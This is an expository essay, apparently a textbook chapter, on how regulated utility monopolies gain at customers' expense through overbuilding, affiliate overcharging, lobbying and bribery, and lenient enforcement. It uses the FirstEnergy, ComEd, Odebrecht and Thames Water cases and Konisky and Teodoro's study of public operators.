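Suppose the network is short of capacity when demand peaks. The utility could build a $100 million substation that will last 40 years, or pay factories $6 million a year to use less power at those times. In the first year, customers would pay $11.5 million for the substation, including a $9 million return and $2.5 million of depreciation. That is nearly twice the cost of paying the factories, but the substation would bring shareholders an extra $2 million, while the payments would bring them nothing. The return shrinks as the substation depreciates,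 but over 40 years, discounted at 7%, the substation would still cost customers about $119 million, compared with $80 million for the payments. About $19 million of the difference would go to shareholders, and the other $20 million would be waste.

This can happen without bribery, and the firm's engineers may sincerely prefer the substation. The commission would have to prove that the payments to factories would have been as reliable. The incentive depends on a generous allowed return. If the commission allowed only 6%, the firm would lose money on each new asset and might neglect the network instead. In the 1970s, Léon Courville and Craig Petersen found signs of the effect in American power generation, but William Boyes did not.

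A second lawful route is for the utility to buy from an affiliate, a company with the same owner. Many utilities belong to a holding company that also owns unregulated businesses. Suppose one of those businesses runs the utility's computers at a cost of $40 million a year, including a normal profit, and charges the utility $50 million. If the commission accepts the bill, customers pay an extra $10 million, which goes to the parent company without raising the utility's regulated profit. This resembles Eskom's contracts with the Gupta companies, except that the common owner is on record and the purchase may be legal.

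A price cap weakens this incentive between reviews, because the utility's loss cancels its sister company's gain. But an inflated bill in the year the regulator uses to set the next cap can raise prices for years, so bills from that year are the most worth checking.

American holding companies overcharged their utilities so widely in the 1920s that Congress passed an act in 1935 requiring service companies within a holding group to charge the group's utilities no more than cost. Congress repealed the act in 2005, and regulators now rely mainly on access to the group's books and on pricing rules. One common rule allows a utility to pay an affiliate no more than the affiliate's cost or the market price, whichever is lower. The rule works well for standard goods such as cable, but a specialised service may have no market price, and its cost depends on how much of the head office's costs the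 parent chooses to assign to it.

### Tenders, publication and limits on renegotiation

Open tendering makes it harder for officials to sell a contract for bribes, provided that they have little discretion over the result. Campos and colleagues recommend objective criteria, such as the lowest price for a finished design. They cite a 2009 study by Anh Tran, who used the internal records of a firm that paid bribes. He found that competitive bidding reduced corruption when price decided the winner but not when officials made subjective judgements. This evidence is more direct than most, but it comes from one firm.

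However, the Abreu e Lima refinery shows that a lowest-price rule cannot stop a cartel, because the bidders can agree on the lowest price beforehand. The rule also suits a standard pipeline better than a purchase with few possible sellers, such as advanced chips for a state's AI computing centre.

An official body that refuses to alter a tender can leave a corrupt politician with fewer favors to sell. In Peru, President Toledo's security chief asked Odebrecht for $35 million in return for a highway contract. According to an Odebrecht executive, Toledo received only $20 million because he could not persuade the country's investment agency to change the terms. Odebrecht still won the contract as the only bidder. Eight renegotiations then raised the highway's cost from $263 million to $654 million.

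Publishing contracts helps rivals and journalists notice odd terms. Stephen Knack and colleagues studied firms in 88 countries and found that they paid fewer and smaller bribes where procurement was more transparent, though countries that publish their contracts may be less corrupt for other reasons. Even in rich countries, governments seldom publish renegotiations in an accessible form, although the costs of Odebrecht's projects grew most at that stage.

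Chile has gone further. Under a 2010 law on public-private partnerships, independent experts review changes to a contract, and the government must put additional works out to open tender, from which it excludes the original contractor. A firm that bids too low can no longer count on recovering its losses through extra work. Campos and colleagues report that renegotiations then fell by more than 90%, but this is a before-and-after comparison in one country, and three of the four researchers had long studied and advised on such contracts. Fewer renegotiations could also mean that the government has given up some useful changes. Review also depends on honest reviewers. Peru required an arbitration panel to approve a change to another highway contract, and prosecutors allege that Odebrecht bribed two of its members with $110,000.

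Petrobras addressed the problem internally. It now requires a second supervisor, from a different reporting line, to review important decisions, and the board cannot dismiss the head of compliance unless a director who represents minority shareholders agrees. The dismissal rule gives a veto to people who lose money from kickbacks and owe nothing to the governing party. A state company without private shareholders would have to give the veto to someone else.

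European Union procurement law also applies tendering rules to private utilities that hold special or exclusive rights, but it does not require tenders for many purchases from affiliates that do at least 80% of their business within the group. This exemption makes it easier to reorganise a group, but it also removes competition from the purchases where the utility's owners have most to gain from overpaying.

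The Averch-Johnson effect needs a different remedy, since a utility can hold an honest tender for a substation that nobody needs. Under RIIO, Ofgem adds a set share of a network company's total spending to its asset base, whether the money goes on equipment or services. The company can then earn a return by paying factories to use less power, so it no longer has to build something to profit.

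## Lobbying, political money and bribery of lawmakers

Lawmakers and regulators can change the rules on tenders and prices, and a regulated monopoly has more reason than most firms to spend money on influencing them. For the utility with a $2 billion asset base described earlier, one more percentage point on the shareholders' return was worth $8 million a year. If a law guaranteed that point for ten years, the firm could spend $10 million on politics and still gain about $70 million, ignoring interest.

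A monopoly that lobbies for a subsidy keeps all of the benefit, while a car maker lobbying for its industry has to share the benefit with its rivals. The monopoly also has a steady income to spend on lobbying, because its customers pay every month and cannot leave. As Stigler argued, each customer loses too little to fight back.

When a utility buys political influence, the money often goes through a campaign group that does not have to name its donors. The group pays for advertisements and helps elect legislators, who owe their seats to the politician behind it. That politician gets them to pass the legislation the utility wants, which may add a small separate charge, called a rider, to every customer's electricity bill.

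### FirstEnergy and House Bill 6

The holding company FirstEnergy owns regulated electricity networks in Ohio. It also owned the state's two nuclear plants through a subsidiary, FirstEnergy Solutions, which lost a lot of money and filed for bankruptcy in March 2018. Three bills to subsidise the plants failed in 2017. FirstEnergy meanwhile helped Larry Householder become speaker of the Ohio House, and he got a fourth bill passed.

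The company admitted this in its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. Prosecutors agreed to drop a conspiracy charge if the company paid a penalty and cooperated. Householder controlled Generation Now, a group registered under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, which let it keep its donors secret. Between 2017 and March 2020, FirstEnergy gave the group $16.9 million and FirstEnergy Solutions gave it $43.1 million.

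From 2018, FirstEnergy sent much of its share through Partners for Progress, another 501(c)(4) group, which had no other source of funds. Executives helped choose the group's three directors, two of whom were FirstEnergy lobbyists, and had it incorporated in Delaware because the law there made it harder for outsiders to learn who was behind it. The main payments to Generation Now were as follows.

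| Date | Amount | What Householder was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1 million, in quarterly instalments | Starting his campaign to become speaker |
| March to August 2018 | $900,000, through Partners for Progress | Supporting candidates who would vote for him |
| October 2018 | $500,000 from FirstEnergy Solutions, most of it handed to him at a meeting | Preparing for the November election |
| April to October 2019 | Over $53 million, mostly from FirstEnergy Solutions | Passing House Bill 6 and fighting its repeal |
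| March 2020 | $2 million, through Partners for Progress | Seeking a change in term limits that could have kept him in office for 16 more years |

More than 90% of the money therefore arrived after Householder became speaker in January 2019. Much of it paid for what ABC News' *Utility will pay $20 million to avoid prosecution in Ohio bribery scheme* describes as a $38 million dirty-tricks campaign to keep a repeal referendum off the ballot. As a fallback, Householder had a replacement bill that would call the new charge a tax, which Ohio voters cannot overturn by referendum.

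House Bill 6, which became law in July 2019, promised the nuclear plants more than $1 billion. FirstEnergy expected to lose the plants in the bankruptcy, but the law also benefited its networks through a "decoupling" clause, which fixed part of their revenue at the level of 2018, a year of high electricity sales. For example, if the networks had collected $1 billion from homes and businesses in 2018 and falling sales would have cut this by $40 million, customers would have made up the difference through a surcharge. Many states use decoupling so that utilities do not lose money when customers save energy. Ohio's law abolished the energy-saving programmes but let FirstEnergy keep collecting compensation for sales lost because of them.

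### The payment to the regulator

FirstEnergy also faced a rate case due in 2024, which its executives called the "Ohio hole". According to the prosecution's opening statement, reported in News 5 Cleveland's *'They bought people'*, the company seemed to be earning too much, and the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio would probably have ordered it to cut its prices. More than 85% of chief executive Chuck Jones's pay depended on the share price.

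Sam Randazzo was a lawyer for large industrial electricity users, who often opposed FirstEnergy before the commission. Customers like these are supposed to be a check on a utility's figures in a rate case. But Randazzo also worked for FirstEnergy, which paid his companies over $22 million between 2010 and January 2019. In 2015, it agreed to raise his fees in exchange for his clients dropping their opposition to one of its rate plans.

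In December 2018, Jones and a senior vice president, Michael Dowling, visited Randazzo at home. They discussed the fees remaining under his consulting agreement and the vacant post of commission chairman. On 2 January 2019, FirstEnergy wired $4,333,333 to one of Randazzo's companies to cover six years of fees, though it was not legally obliged to pay then. Governor Mike DeWine appointed Randazzo to the post a month later. DeWine has said he did not know about the consulting arrangement, according to The Independent's *Trial of ex-FirstEnergy executives charged in $60M Ohio bribery scheme*, and nobody has accused him of wrongdoing.

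In November 2019, the commission cancelled the requirement for a 2024 rate case. FirstEnergy's share price rose, and the next day an executive sent Randazzo a picture of the increase and thanked him. The company has admitted that it paid him for official favours. Lawyers for Jones and Dowling deny this. They say the money was a settlement meant for Randazzo's industrial clients and that he stole it, according to WVXU's *Bribery trial for two former FirstEnergy executives underway in Akron* (2026).

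### What customers paid and who was punished

The FBI arrested Householder in July 2020, before the nuclear charge had reached any bills. The charge would have cost a household up to 85 cents a month, but a court blocked it in December and lawmakers repealed it in 2021. Another part of the law made customers subsidise two old coal plants until mid-2025. The main beneficiaries were three other utilities, American Electric Power, Duke Energy and AES Ohio, according to News 5 Cleveland's *FirstEnergy public corruption trial begins*. Lawmakers voted to end that subsidy in 2025, according to WVXU's *Coal power plant scheduled for closure gets lifeline with Ohio bill* (2026). Benefits for other companies can win a bill extra allies and make it harder to repeal, even after prosecutors have exposed the bribery behind it.

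In 2023 a jury convicted Householder and Matt Borges, a lobbyist and former state Republican Party chairman, of racketeering. Householder received 20 years and was still fighting his sentence at the US Supreme Court in early 2026. Borges received five years and has left prison. Generation Now pleaded guilty. Randazzo pleaded not guilty and died in 2024.

The state's trial of Jones and Dowling ended in March 2026 with a hung jury. A grand jury indicted them again in June on a combined 22 counts, including bribery, according to WVXU's *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial* (2026). They also face federal racketeering charges. The company's admissions do not bind them, and it is hard to prove that a payment was corrupt when there is a plausible contract for it and the man who received it is dead.

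FirstEnergy itself has paid or been ordered to pay about $600 million: $230 million under its federal agreement, $100 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission, $20 million to settle the state's criminal investigation, and $250 million to customers under a November 2025 order from the utilities commission. WVXU's *State wraps up its case in FirstEnergy trial* (2026) reports the last two sums. An investors' lawsuit is ongoing, and a federal appeals court agreed in September to review its class-action status a second time (Corso, 2026, *6th Circ. To Mull Comcast Ruling In FirstEnergy Investor Suit*).

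The penalties come to ten times what Generation Now received. But a firm that thought it had a one-in-five chance of being caught would put the expected cost of a $600 million penalty at $120 million, and might accept that risk for a law worth over a billion dollars.

### Jobs in place of cash in Illinois

Commonwealth Edison, or ComEd, which distributes electricity in northern Illinois, spent far less because it was courting a politician who already had power. Michael Madigan was speaker of the Illinois House for all but two years between 1983 and 2021. ComEd paid five of his political allies $1.3 million over eight years under contracts that required no work, mostly in monthly cheques of $4,000 to $5,000, according to CBS News' *Madigan's high-powered appeals team urges 7th Circuit to overturn former speaker's conviction*. It also paid $1.8 million to the law firm of Victor Reyes, who raised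 funds for Madigan.

These payments let Madigan reward loyal supporters at no cost to himself. ComEd recorded them as ordinary consulting fees and legal bills. The arrangement resembles Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which a politician values employing unneeded workers more than the wages they are paid.

During the same years, the legislature passed three major energy laws that ComEd wanted. The first, in 2011, set ComEd's allowed return by a formula tied to the interest rate on US government bonds, which left the state's utility commission less room to cut it. ComEd finalised its contract with Reyes's firm the day before the final vote. In a 2020 deferred prosecution agreement, the company admitted the scheme and accepted a $200 million fine. It also accepted an estimate that the legislation was worth more than $150 million to it, over 100 times what the five allies received.

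Madigan's lawyers argued that he never agreed to exchange anything, took no cash from ComEd, and often cut back its demands. Cutting back those demands is weak evidence of innocence, since a speaker who can block or trim a bill has something to sell. In February 2025, a jury convicted him on ten counts, acquitted him on seven and could not agree on six. He is serving seven and a half years. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict on 27 April 2026, finding a clear link between the laws and over $3 million in benefits for his allies (CBS News, *Appeals court upholds former Illinois House Speaker Michael Madigan's corruption conviction*, 2026). In July he asked the US Supreme Court to review it, arguing that the prosecution threatened lawful dealings between officials and constituents (Bott, *Madigan Asks Supreme Court To Review His Bribery Verdict*, 2026).

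The same appeals court threw out the convictions of two people on the other side of the deal, ComEd's former chief executive Anne Pramaggiore and the lobbyist Michael McClain. A jury had convicted them in 2023, a year before the Supreme Court ruled that the federal bribery statute used in their case does not cover gratuities, which are rewards given after an official act without a prior agreement. Madigan's trial began after that ruling, so the judge could take it into account when instructing his jury. The appeals judges stressed that they were not calling Pramaggiore and McClain innocent, and they left prosecutors free to try them again, as Shaw Local's *Federal appeals court says retrial is on the table for ComEd CEO* (2026) reports. By late October, both were discussing plea deals instead, according to *Ex-ComEd CEO, Lobbyist Signal Plea Deal Over Retrial* (Bott, 2026). Two other defendants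 did not appeal and have served their sentences.

The Supreme Court's ruling makes it safer for a utility to build influence over time by rewarding legislators after each helpful vote. If the utility never discusses the rewards beforehand, it may stay outside that statute, even though every legislator can see the pattern.

### What remains under public ownership

Public ownership would have removed the motive that prosecutors attribute to Jones, because a municipal utility has no shares that rise when a regulator cancels a rate case. It would also have left no shareholders to gain from ComEd's formula. But managers of a public operator still depend on political decisions about their budgets, tariffs and new capital, so they lobby the ministries that own the operator.

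State-owned companies sometimes contest government policy openly. In 2022 the French government, which held about 84% of the electricity company EDF, made it sell more power to its rivals at a low fixed price to hold down bills. EDF challenged the order in court and demanded €8.34 billion in compensation from the state. It had private shareholders to answer to, and the state bought them out the following year. A fully state-owned company would be more likely to make such a complaint in private, where customers cannot judge it.

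A state company's money can also go directly to political parties. The French oil company Elf Aquitaine was under state control until 1994. Loïk Le Floch-Prigent, who ran it from 1989 to 1993, testified that Elf had long given secret money to parties, chiefly the Gaullist RPR, and that President François Mitterrand asked him to spread it more evenly. In 2003 a Paris court sentenced Le Floch-Prigent to five years in prison for misusing company assets. His account of what Mitterrand said is less certain than the fact that money went missing, because he had an interest in spreading the blame. If the account is accurate, Mitterrand knew of the state company's payments and wanted a larger share for his own side.

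Since 1974, Italian law has banned donations to political parties from companies that are more than 20% publicly owned. In the early 1990s, prosecutors in Milan found that parties were collecting money from these companies' suppliers, including contractors to Enel, then the state's electricity monopoly. An Enel director admitted taking money for the party that had put him on the board.

Employees of a publicly owned utility can lobby the officials who control it and also help to elect them. In the 2013 Los Angeles mayoral election, the main union at the city's Department of Water and Power was the largest donor to a committee that spent millions of dollars supporting Wendy Greuel. The winner would name the utility's board and influence its pay settlements. Her opponent, Eric Garcetti, made the union's money an issue and won. The city then agreed a contract with the union that postponed a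 pay rise. Voters knew about the union's money because campaign law required the committee to disclose it, whereas Ohio's voters could not see who was funding Generation Now.

Users who benefit from public ownership can also influence policy. The Indian state of Punjab has given farmers free electricity from its state-owned utility for most of the time since 1997, and governments have found it hard to withdraw the benefit because so many votes depend on it.

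Public ownership therefore removes the motive to lobby for the operator's shareholders, but not for nearly everyone else. Suppliers, staff and users also want favours from a private monopoly, but they have to ask its managers, and granting a favour reduces profit unless the commission lets the company charge customers for it. When the state owns the operator, they can ask politicians, who may gain votes or donations by agreeing.

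These lobbies usually have less at stake than a private owner would. A contractor with a 10% margin on the town grid's $5 million substation could make $500,000 once, and might still lose the tender. A private owner that obtained an unearned 5% increase in the grid's $20 million revenue would keep an extra $1 million every year. Public ownership therefore seems likely to replace one very large lobby with several smaller ones. Their combined influence could still be greater where the operator buys a lot from a few suppliers, or where its workforce is a large part of the electorate.

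### Charging customers for political spending

Lobbying costs a private utility least when its customers pay for it. American commissions have limited power to restrict what a utility says. In 1980, the Supreme Court struck down a New York order that barred utilities from discussing public controversies in leaflets sent with their bills. But regulators can decide who pays for lobbying. Federal accounting rules put spending meant to influence public officials in a separate account, and utilities normally cannot recover that spending through their rates.

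The reach of rules against charging utility customers for lobbying depends largely on what counts as influence. The owners of a planned power line through West Virginia spent about $6 million on public relations and lobbying to win approval for it, and tried to recover the money from customers even after abandoning the line. Two local residents, Keryn Newman and Alison Haverty, fought the charge for years. A federal appeals court sided with them in 2022, holding that the restriction also covers indirect attempts to influence officials through public opinion. In 2023, Colorado, Connecticut and Maine passed broader laws that also stop utilities from charging customers for membership of trade associations that lobby.

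The ban mainly affects speculative campaigns. Suppose a campaign costs $5 million and has a one-in-ten chance of winning a law worth $30 million. Its expected value is only $3 million, so shareholders would not pay for it, but managers might still try it with customers' money. If the chance were one in two, the expected value would be $15 million and shareholders would pay. House Bill 6 offered a far higher return per dollar spent.

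Enforcement also relies on honest bookkeeping. Federal auditors reported in 2022 that FirstEnergy's utilities had recorded some lobbying costs for House Bill 6 as ordinary operating expenses, and that someone may have bypassed the company's controls to hide what the money was for. An outsider reading the accounts would have struggled to spot this. FirstEnergy's agreement with prosecutors barred it from recovering the $230 million penalty from customers. It also required the company to publish its payments to 501(c)(4) groups every quarter, but only for the agreement's three-year term. A permanent rule for all utilities would let a rival or a journalist see such payments before a vote.

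Customers or taxpayers pay for all of a publicly owned utility's lobbying because it has no shareholders to bear the cost, so the equivalent rule has to limit the spending itself. California's Supreme Court set such a limit in 1976, when it ruled that public bodies may not use public money to campaign in an election without clear legal authority. The ruling does not cover donations by a utility's contractors or union.

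## Lenient enforcement by owners and regulators

A rule does little to restrain an operator if its enforcer leaves breaches unpunished. Suppose a state environment agency finds that a town's power grid has leaked oil into a river, and considers a $1 million fine. If the town owns the grid, its 100,000 households will pay $10 each through their bills or local taxes, and the managers and councillors may lose nothing. If the agency and the grid belong to the same government, the fine only moves money between two of its accounts, while the publicity embarrasses the ministers responsible for both.

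If private investors own the grid and the regulator doesn't let the firm raise prices to cover a fine, the investors pay it and have a reason to prevent the next leak. But no other firm can supply the town, so the agency may worry that a heavy fine will bankrupt the firm or deter the investors who pay for new cables.

### When governments regulate governments

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, argue that public operators have weaker reasons than private ones to obey regulators. Pollution controls cost both the same, but a private utility can recover the money in a rate case, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. A public operator is also more likely to have allies who can get a penalty overturned, and regulators who expect that outcome have less reason to pursue a penalty. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example,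 lost a series of court decisions over the environmental harm from its Tellico Dam, and then won an exemption from Congress.

Konisky and Teodoro tested the argument on two US laws. Under the Clean Air Act, they compared 532 public power plants and hospitals with 3,579 private ones from 2000 to 2011. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, they compared 3,797 public water utilities with 480 private ones from 2010 to 2013, all serving at least 10,000 people. They controlled for earlier violations and penalties, differences between states and years, the type or size of facility, and the income and ethnic make-up of the surrounding county. The penalty results below cover only facilities that had broken the rules.

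| Law | Measure | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Any breach during the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Clean Air Act | Serious or persistent breach ("high-priority violator") | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | Breaches of health standards | 14% more | Yes |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | Breaches of testing and reporting rules | 29% more | Yes |
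| Clean Air Act | Any punitive measure | 1% less likely | No |
| Clean Air Act | Fine | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | Formal enforcement action | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The differences in violations are consistent but small. Each year, about one more power plant or hospital in a hundred breaks the air rules, and there is one more health violation for every 50 water utilities. The largest gap is in testing and reporting, which depend more on managers than on the quality of the local river.

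The evidence of leniency is weaker, because only the gap in fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the other two gaps still count, since their data cover nearly every regulated facility. But even with complete data, chance affects which violators a regulator punishes. If regulators treated all water utilities alike, a gap at least as large as the one for formal enforcement would appear about 18% of the time. Water utilities are the closest of the three groups to a bottleneck, since many power plants and hospitals have competitors.

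Ownership was also not random. Public operators may have taken on places that private firms did not want, and county averages capture such differences only roughly. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air comparison to all large polluters, public facilities still had more violations, but the gap was no longer significant. An earlier study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think its detailed results broadly agree with theirs. The data also contain only the violations that regulators recorded, so the true gap is larger if regulators overlook more violations by public operators. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions.

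The study also provides little evidence about how a state penalizes utilities it owns, because local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and 95% of the public water utilities, while state and federal agencies enforced the rules.

### How debt blunts a fine

A fine can't cost a company's shareholders more than their shares are worth. Suppose a breach would save the private owners of the town grid $8 million, which they could take out as dividends, but would certainly bring a fine of $30 million. Owners whose shares are worth $50 million would lose $22 million overall, so they have good reason to obey. If the company has borrowed so heavily that their shares are worth only $5 million, the fine bankrupts it. The owners lose the $5 million but keep the $8 million, for a net gain of $3 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

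The rest of the fine falls on the company's lenders. In an ordinary industry, the company would close and competitors would take its customers. But a grid has to keep running, so the regulator needs investors to put in new money, and they can ask for leniency before they agree.

### Thames Water's penalties

Thames Water, a private monopoly with about 16 million customers in and around London, owes about £20 billion. It has paid its shareholders nearly £13 billion in dividends since privatisation in 1989, according to Shearer in *The only way to save Thames Water is through public ownership*. Shearer is campaigning for the state to take over the company, and the dividend total does not show how much of the debt paid for dividends rather than pipes.

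By law, Ofwat must allow efficient water companies to finance their work, so it has to consider investors. For years it preferred settlements to fines. In 2014 it fined Thames Water £1 for misreporting sewer flooding data, alongside a package worth £86 million to customers and communities. In 2021 it proposed another £1 fine, for licence breaches, because the company had offered £11.1 million in compensation and promised to fix the problems. Settlements like these can serve customers better than fines, which go to the Treasury. But outsiders cannot tell what penalty the company would have faced if it had refused to settle.

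In May 2025, Ofwat imposed its largest penalty ever, fining Thames Water £104.5 million for failures at its sewage works. Ofwat's chief executive, David Black, said the company had not come up with an acceptable redress package, according to AJ Bell's *Thames Water hit with biggest ever fine over pollution and dividends*. Ofwat fined the company another £18.2 million for two dividends, of £37.5 million and £131.3 million, that did not reflect its performance. It also barred the company from paying further dividends without Ofwat's approval, as *Thames Water hit with record £123 million fine by Ofwat* reports.

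Three months later, Ofwat (2025) let the company postpone most of the payment. Thames Water had to pay 20%, or £24.5 million, by the end of September, and Katz (2025), in *Letter from Lord Katz to Baroness Blower*, confirmed for the government that it had done so. The other £98.2 million is due on 31 March 2030, or 30 days after Thames Water either leaves special administration or completes a refinancing that leaves it with more cash, if that is sooner. If the postponed sum carries no interest and is paid only in 2030, the delay reduces its real cost by about a third, based on the 9.7% interest Thames Water pays on an emergency loan.

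### Bargaining over future fines

Thames Water's shareholders stopped supporting it in 2024, and Ofwat placed it under closer monitoring. The American investment firm KKR abandoned a rescue bid in June 2025, the same day a government-commissioned review of the water industry published its interim report (Haile and Gill, 2025, *Can water regulation be 'reset'?*). The main remaining bidder was London & Valley Water, a consortium of more than 100 lenders that hold about £17 billion of Thames Water's debt.

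In April 2026, City AM's *Thames Water could dodge fines under controversial new Ofwat deal* cited a Financial Times report that Ofwat was preparing to accept repair promises from Thames Water instead of imposing new fines until 2030, and to suspend or relax some of the company's pollution and leak targets. Ofwat's board was divided over the rescue, according to Reuters' *UK's Ofwat board split over approval for Thames Water rescue deal* (2026). In June the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, said the lenders' plan did not do enough for customers or the environment. By July, Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who called nationalisation the best solution. Reuters' *Thames Water creditors propose 'golden share' to avoid nationalization* (2026) quotes a source close to the lenders as saying they could go to court if the government took control.

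Thames Water's lenders sought a temporary waiver of some penalties in what they called their final offer, made at the start of December, according to LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing*. In return, they would set aside £1.47 billion to fix the company's problems, up from £858 million. They would also put in £3.5 billion of equity, lend more than £6.5 billion and write off 40% of what the company owes them, up from 30%. They would take no dividends during a turnaround of nearly ten years, and would give the government a "golden share" that would let it veto large asset sales and foreign takeovers.

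Thames Water's board supports the plan, and Ofwat is reviewing it. The company is now under less time pressure because its lenders have provided another £2.4 billion, enough to last until autumn 2027. LBC's *Thames Water unveils proposals to push back debts due* (2026) reports that the company is also seeking to delay repayments on more than £12 billion of debt from March 2027 to March 2028.

The £1.47 billion fund is larger than the £900 million or more in penalties that MPs expect the company to incur over five years. But the fund would improve sewage works that the lenders would own, whereas money paid in fines would leave the company. The lenders could also earn a return on the spending if Ofwat added it to the asset base. The offer is a concession only to the extent that it pays for work the company would not otherwise have to do.

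Earlier penalties do not seem to have done much to reduce river pollution. *Revealed* (Dunn, 2026) describes Peter Hammond's analysis of Thames Water's own data from 224 sewage works. Hammond counted 39,404 spills of untreated sewage between 2021 and 2025 and judged at least 8,499 of them illegal, with no decline over the period. These are his assessments, not court findings. The company told Dunn that its investments were showing early signs of progress.

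### The Cunliffe review and the end of Ofwat

In 2024 the government asked Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to lead the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed how the state regulates the industry. The government excluded nationalisation from the review because of its cost. This left a dilemma, according to Helm's *Water after the Cunliffe Commission*, because investors wanted higher returns and stable rules, while restoring public trust called for lower bills and more intervention.

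The commission's final report, in July 2025, made 88 recommendations. The best known was to abolish Ofwat, and the government accepted that recommendation at once. Gill and Haile's *Water reform* (2025) explains that the replacement in England would combine Ofwat's work with that of the Drinking Water Inspectorate and the water-related duties of the Environment Agency and Natural England. It would supervise each company more closely, as financial regulators supervise banks, and rely less on economic models that compare companies. The commission also wanted the regulator to be able to set minimum capital levels, according to Freshfields' *Turning the tide*. This would address the judgment-proof problem directly, because shareholders with more of their own money in a company have more to lose from a fine.

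Ofwat is still operating. In a January 2026 white paper, the government accepted many of the recommendations, but it has yet to present a bill to Parliament. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (EFRA) Committee supports the merger only tentatively. In *Reforming the water sector* (2026), it says it is particularly worried about regulatory capture and asks for strict recruitment rules, published decisions and a say over who runs the new body.

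Their worry is reasonable, because closer supervision gives officials more discretion to treat companies differently, and outsiders would find it harder to tell a favour from a sound judgement about one company's needs. The merger would also remove a second enforcer. Under the deal that Ofwat was considering in April, the Environment Agency, which took Southern Water to court, could still have fined and prosecuted Thames Water. A merged regulator would decide whether to punish a polluter while also having to consider that polluter's finances.

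### Capture, weak capacity or caution

Lenient enforcement alone is poor evidence of capture. A regulator may have too few inspectors or lawyers to pursue a case, or may reasonably decide that keeping the water running matters more than collecting a fine. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of enforcement.

| Explanation | Pattern to expect | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Leniency follows jobs, donations or political ties, and owners continue to take money out | Regulators treat well-connected operators as strictly as others |
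| Lack of capacity | Slow or missed cases across all operators, and fewer of them after the regulator's budget grows | Officials had the proof and dropped the case |
| Protecting the service | Temporary leniency for operators close to insolvency, after their owners have taken losses | Regulators are equally lenient towards operators with plenty of money |

A wish to protect the service explains the postponed fine fairly well. Thames Water was close to running out of money, its shareholders had lost their investment, and Ofwat published the terms and its reasons. It explains the £1 penalties less well, because the company was not close to collapse in 2014 or 2021. But Ofwat treated Southern Water similarly, accepting customer rebates in place of most of its fine, which suggests a general policy of preferring redress to fines rather than a favour to one company. The industry as a whole could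 still have influenced that policy.

Lack of capacity probably also explains some of the leniency. The EFRA Committee asks for set levels of inspection, secure funding from the industry and better checks on the data that companies supply. Yet Hammond found thousands of apparent breaches in the company's own records, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain why regulators did not stop them. Thames Water also blames Ofwat's price settlement, which it says did not fully fund the improvements Ofwat was ordering. If so, the company lacked the means to comply, although its earlier dividend payments weaken that defence.

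Konisky and Teodoro's results also don't explain why regulators fined public operators less often. They may have done so as a favour to fellow officials, or because a fine would have used up the money for repairs. A better test would be to give experienced inspectors the same case files with the owners' names removed. If they recommended equal penalties for public and private violators, but the regulator had fined the public ones less, the type of violation could not explain the gap. Researchers would then need internal emails and meeting records to find out why.

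### Separating owner from regulator

A government that owns an operator can at least place enforcement outside the ministry that runs it. One independent body regulates Scottish Water's charges and another regulates its pollution. Both bodies still depend on the same government for their budgets, and the public would pay any fines they imposed. Penalties on managers, such as lost bonuses or dismissal, avoid that problem, as do court orders that require repairs. Konisky and Teodoro also suggest subsidies to help public operators comply, which would work better for operators that lack money than for those unwilling to comply.

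Rescuing a private company can bring the conflict back. A golden share would give the British government some responsibility for Thames Water's decisions but no share of its profits. The conflict would be stronger if the government were funding the company in special administration, because its own regulators might need to fine the company. However, under the payment plan, Thames Water would not normally owe the rest of its 2025 penalties until it had left administration, so the government would probably not have to pay them.

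### Letting the owner fail

Special administration allows an owner to fail while the service continues. If a water company becomes insolvent or fails in its basic duties, the government or Ofwat can ask the High Court to appoint an administrator, who runs the service while the company restructures its debts and looks for a buyer. British law has a similar procedure for railways. When Railtrack, the private owner of the national rail network, ran out of money in 2001, administrators took charge and trains kept running. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over a year later.

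The procedure strengthens a regulator only if investors believe the government will use it. The EFRA Committee's *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026) says the rules on poor performance are so vague that only insolvency seems a credible trigger. A company can therefore pollute for years without its owners risking their licence, as long as it can still borrow. The committee wants clear performance thresholds and earlier intervention when owners ignore an order to put in more equity.

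The concessions lenders can win also depend on what administration would cost the government. Suppose administration would cost it an unrecoverable £2 billion, while a private rescue would cost it only the penalties it agreed to waive. The government would then be better off agreeing even if the lenders demanded almost £2 billion in waived penalties. If a good plan for selling the company cut the unrecoverable cost to £500 million, the lenders could not expect more than that in concessions. Thames Water's lenders improved their offer after Reynolds criticised it and Burnham threatened nationalisation, as one would expect if the threat had become more believable.

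The committee thinks a later sale could offset the government's costs. It rejects the Cunliffe review's suggestion that struggling companies may need relief from fines, although it accepts that they can fall into a "doom loop" in which fines leave less money for repairs. These positions are compatible only if the government is willing to use special administration. Otherwise, refusing relief could leave customers paying for the fines while the pipes still leak. Special administration may also raise other companies' borrowing costs, because lenders will have seen a government impose losses.

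### Enforcement by another level of government

A higher level of government has less reason to protect a local operator, because it does not pay the fine or run the service. Most of the public facilities that Konisky and Teodoro studied were already regulated by a higher level of government, and they still faced fewer fines for air pollution than private facilities did. This separation may still help, since regulators might be even more lenient towards operators owned by their own government. Konisky and Teodoro's results for different levels of government are mixed, and the groups are too small to show whether it does. The Tellico Dam suggests one advantage of separation, because a town that breaks federal law would find it harder than a federal corporation to get an exemption from Congress.

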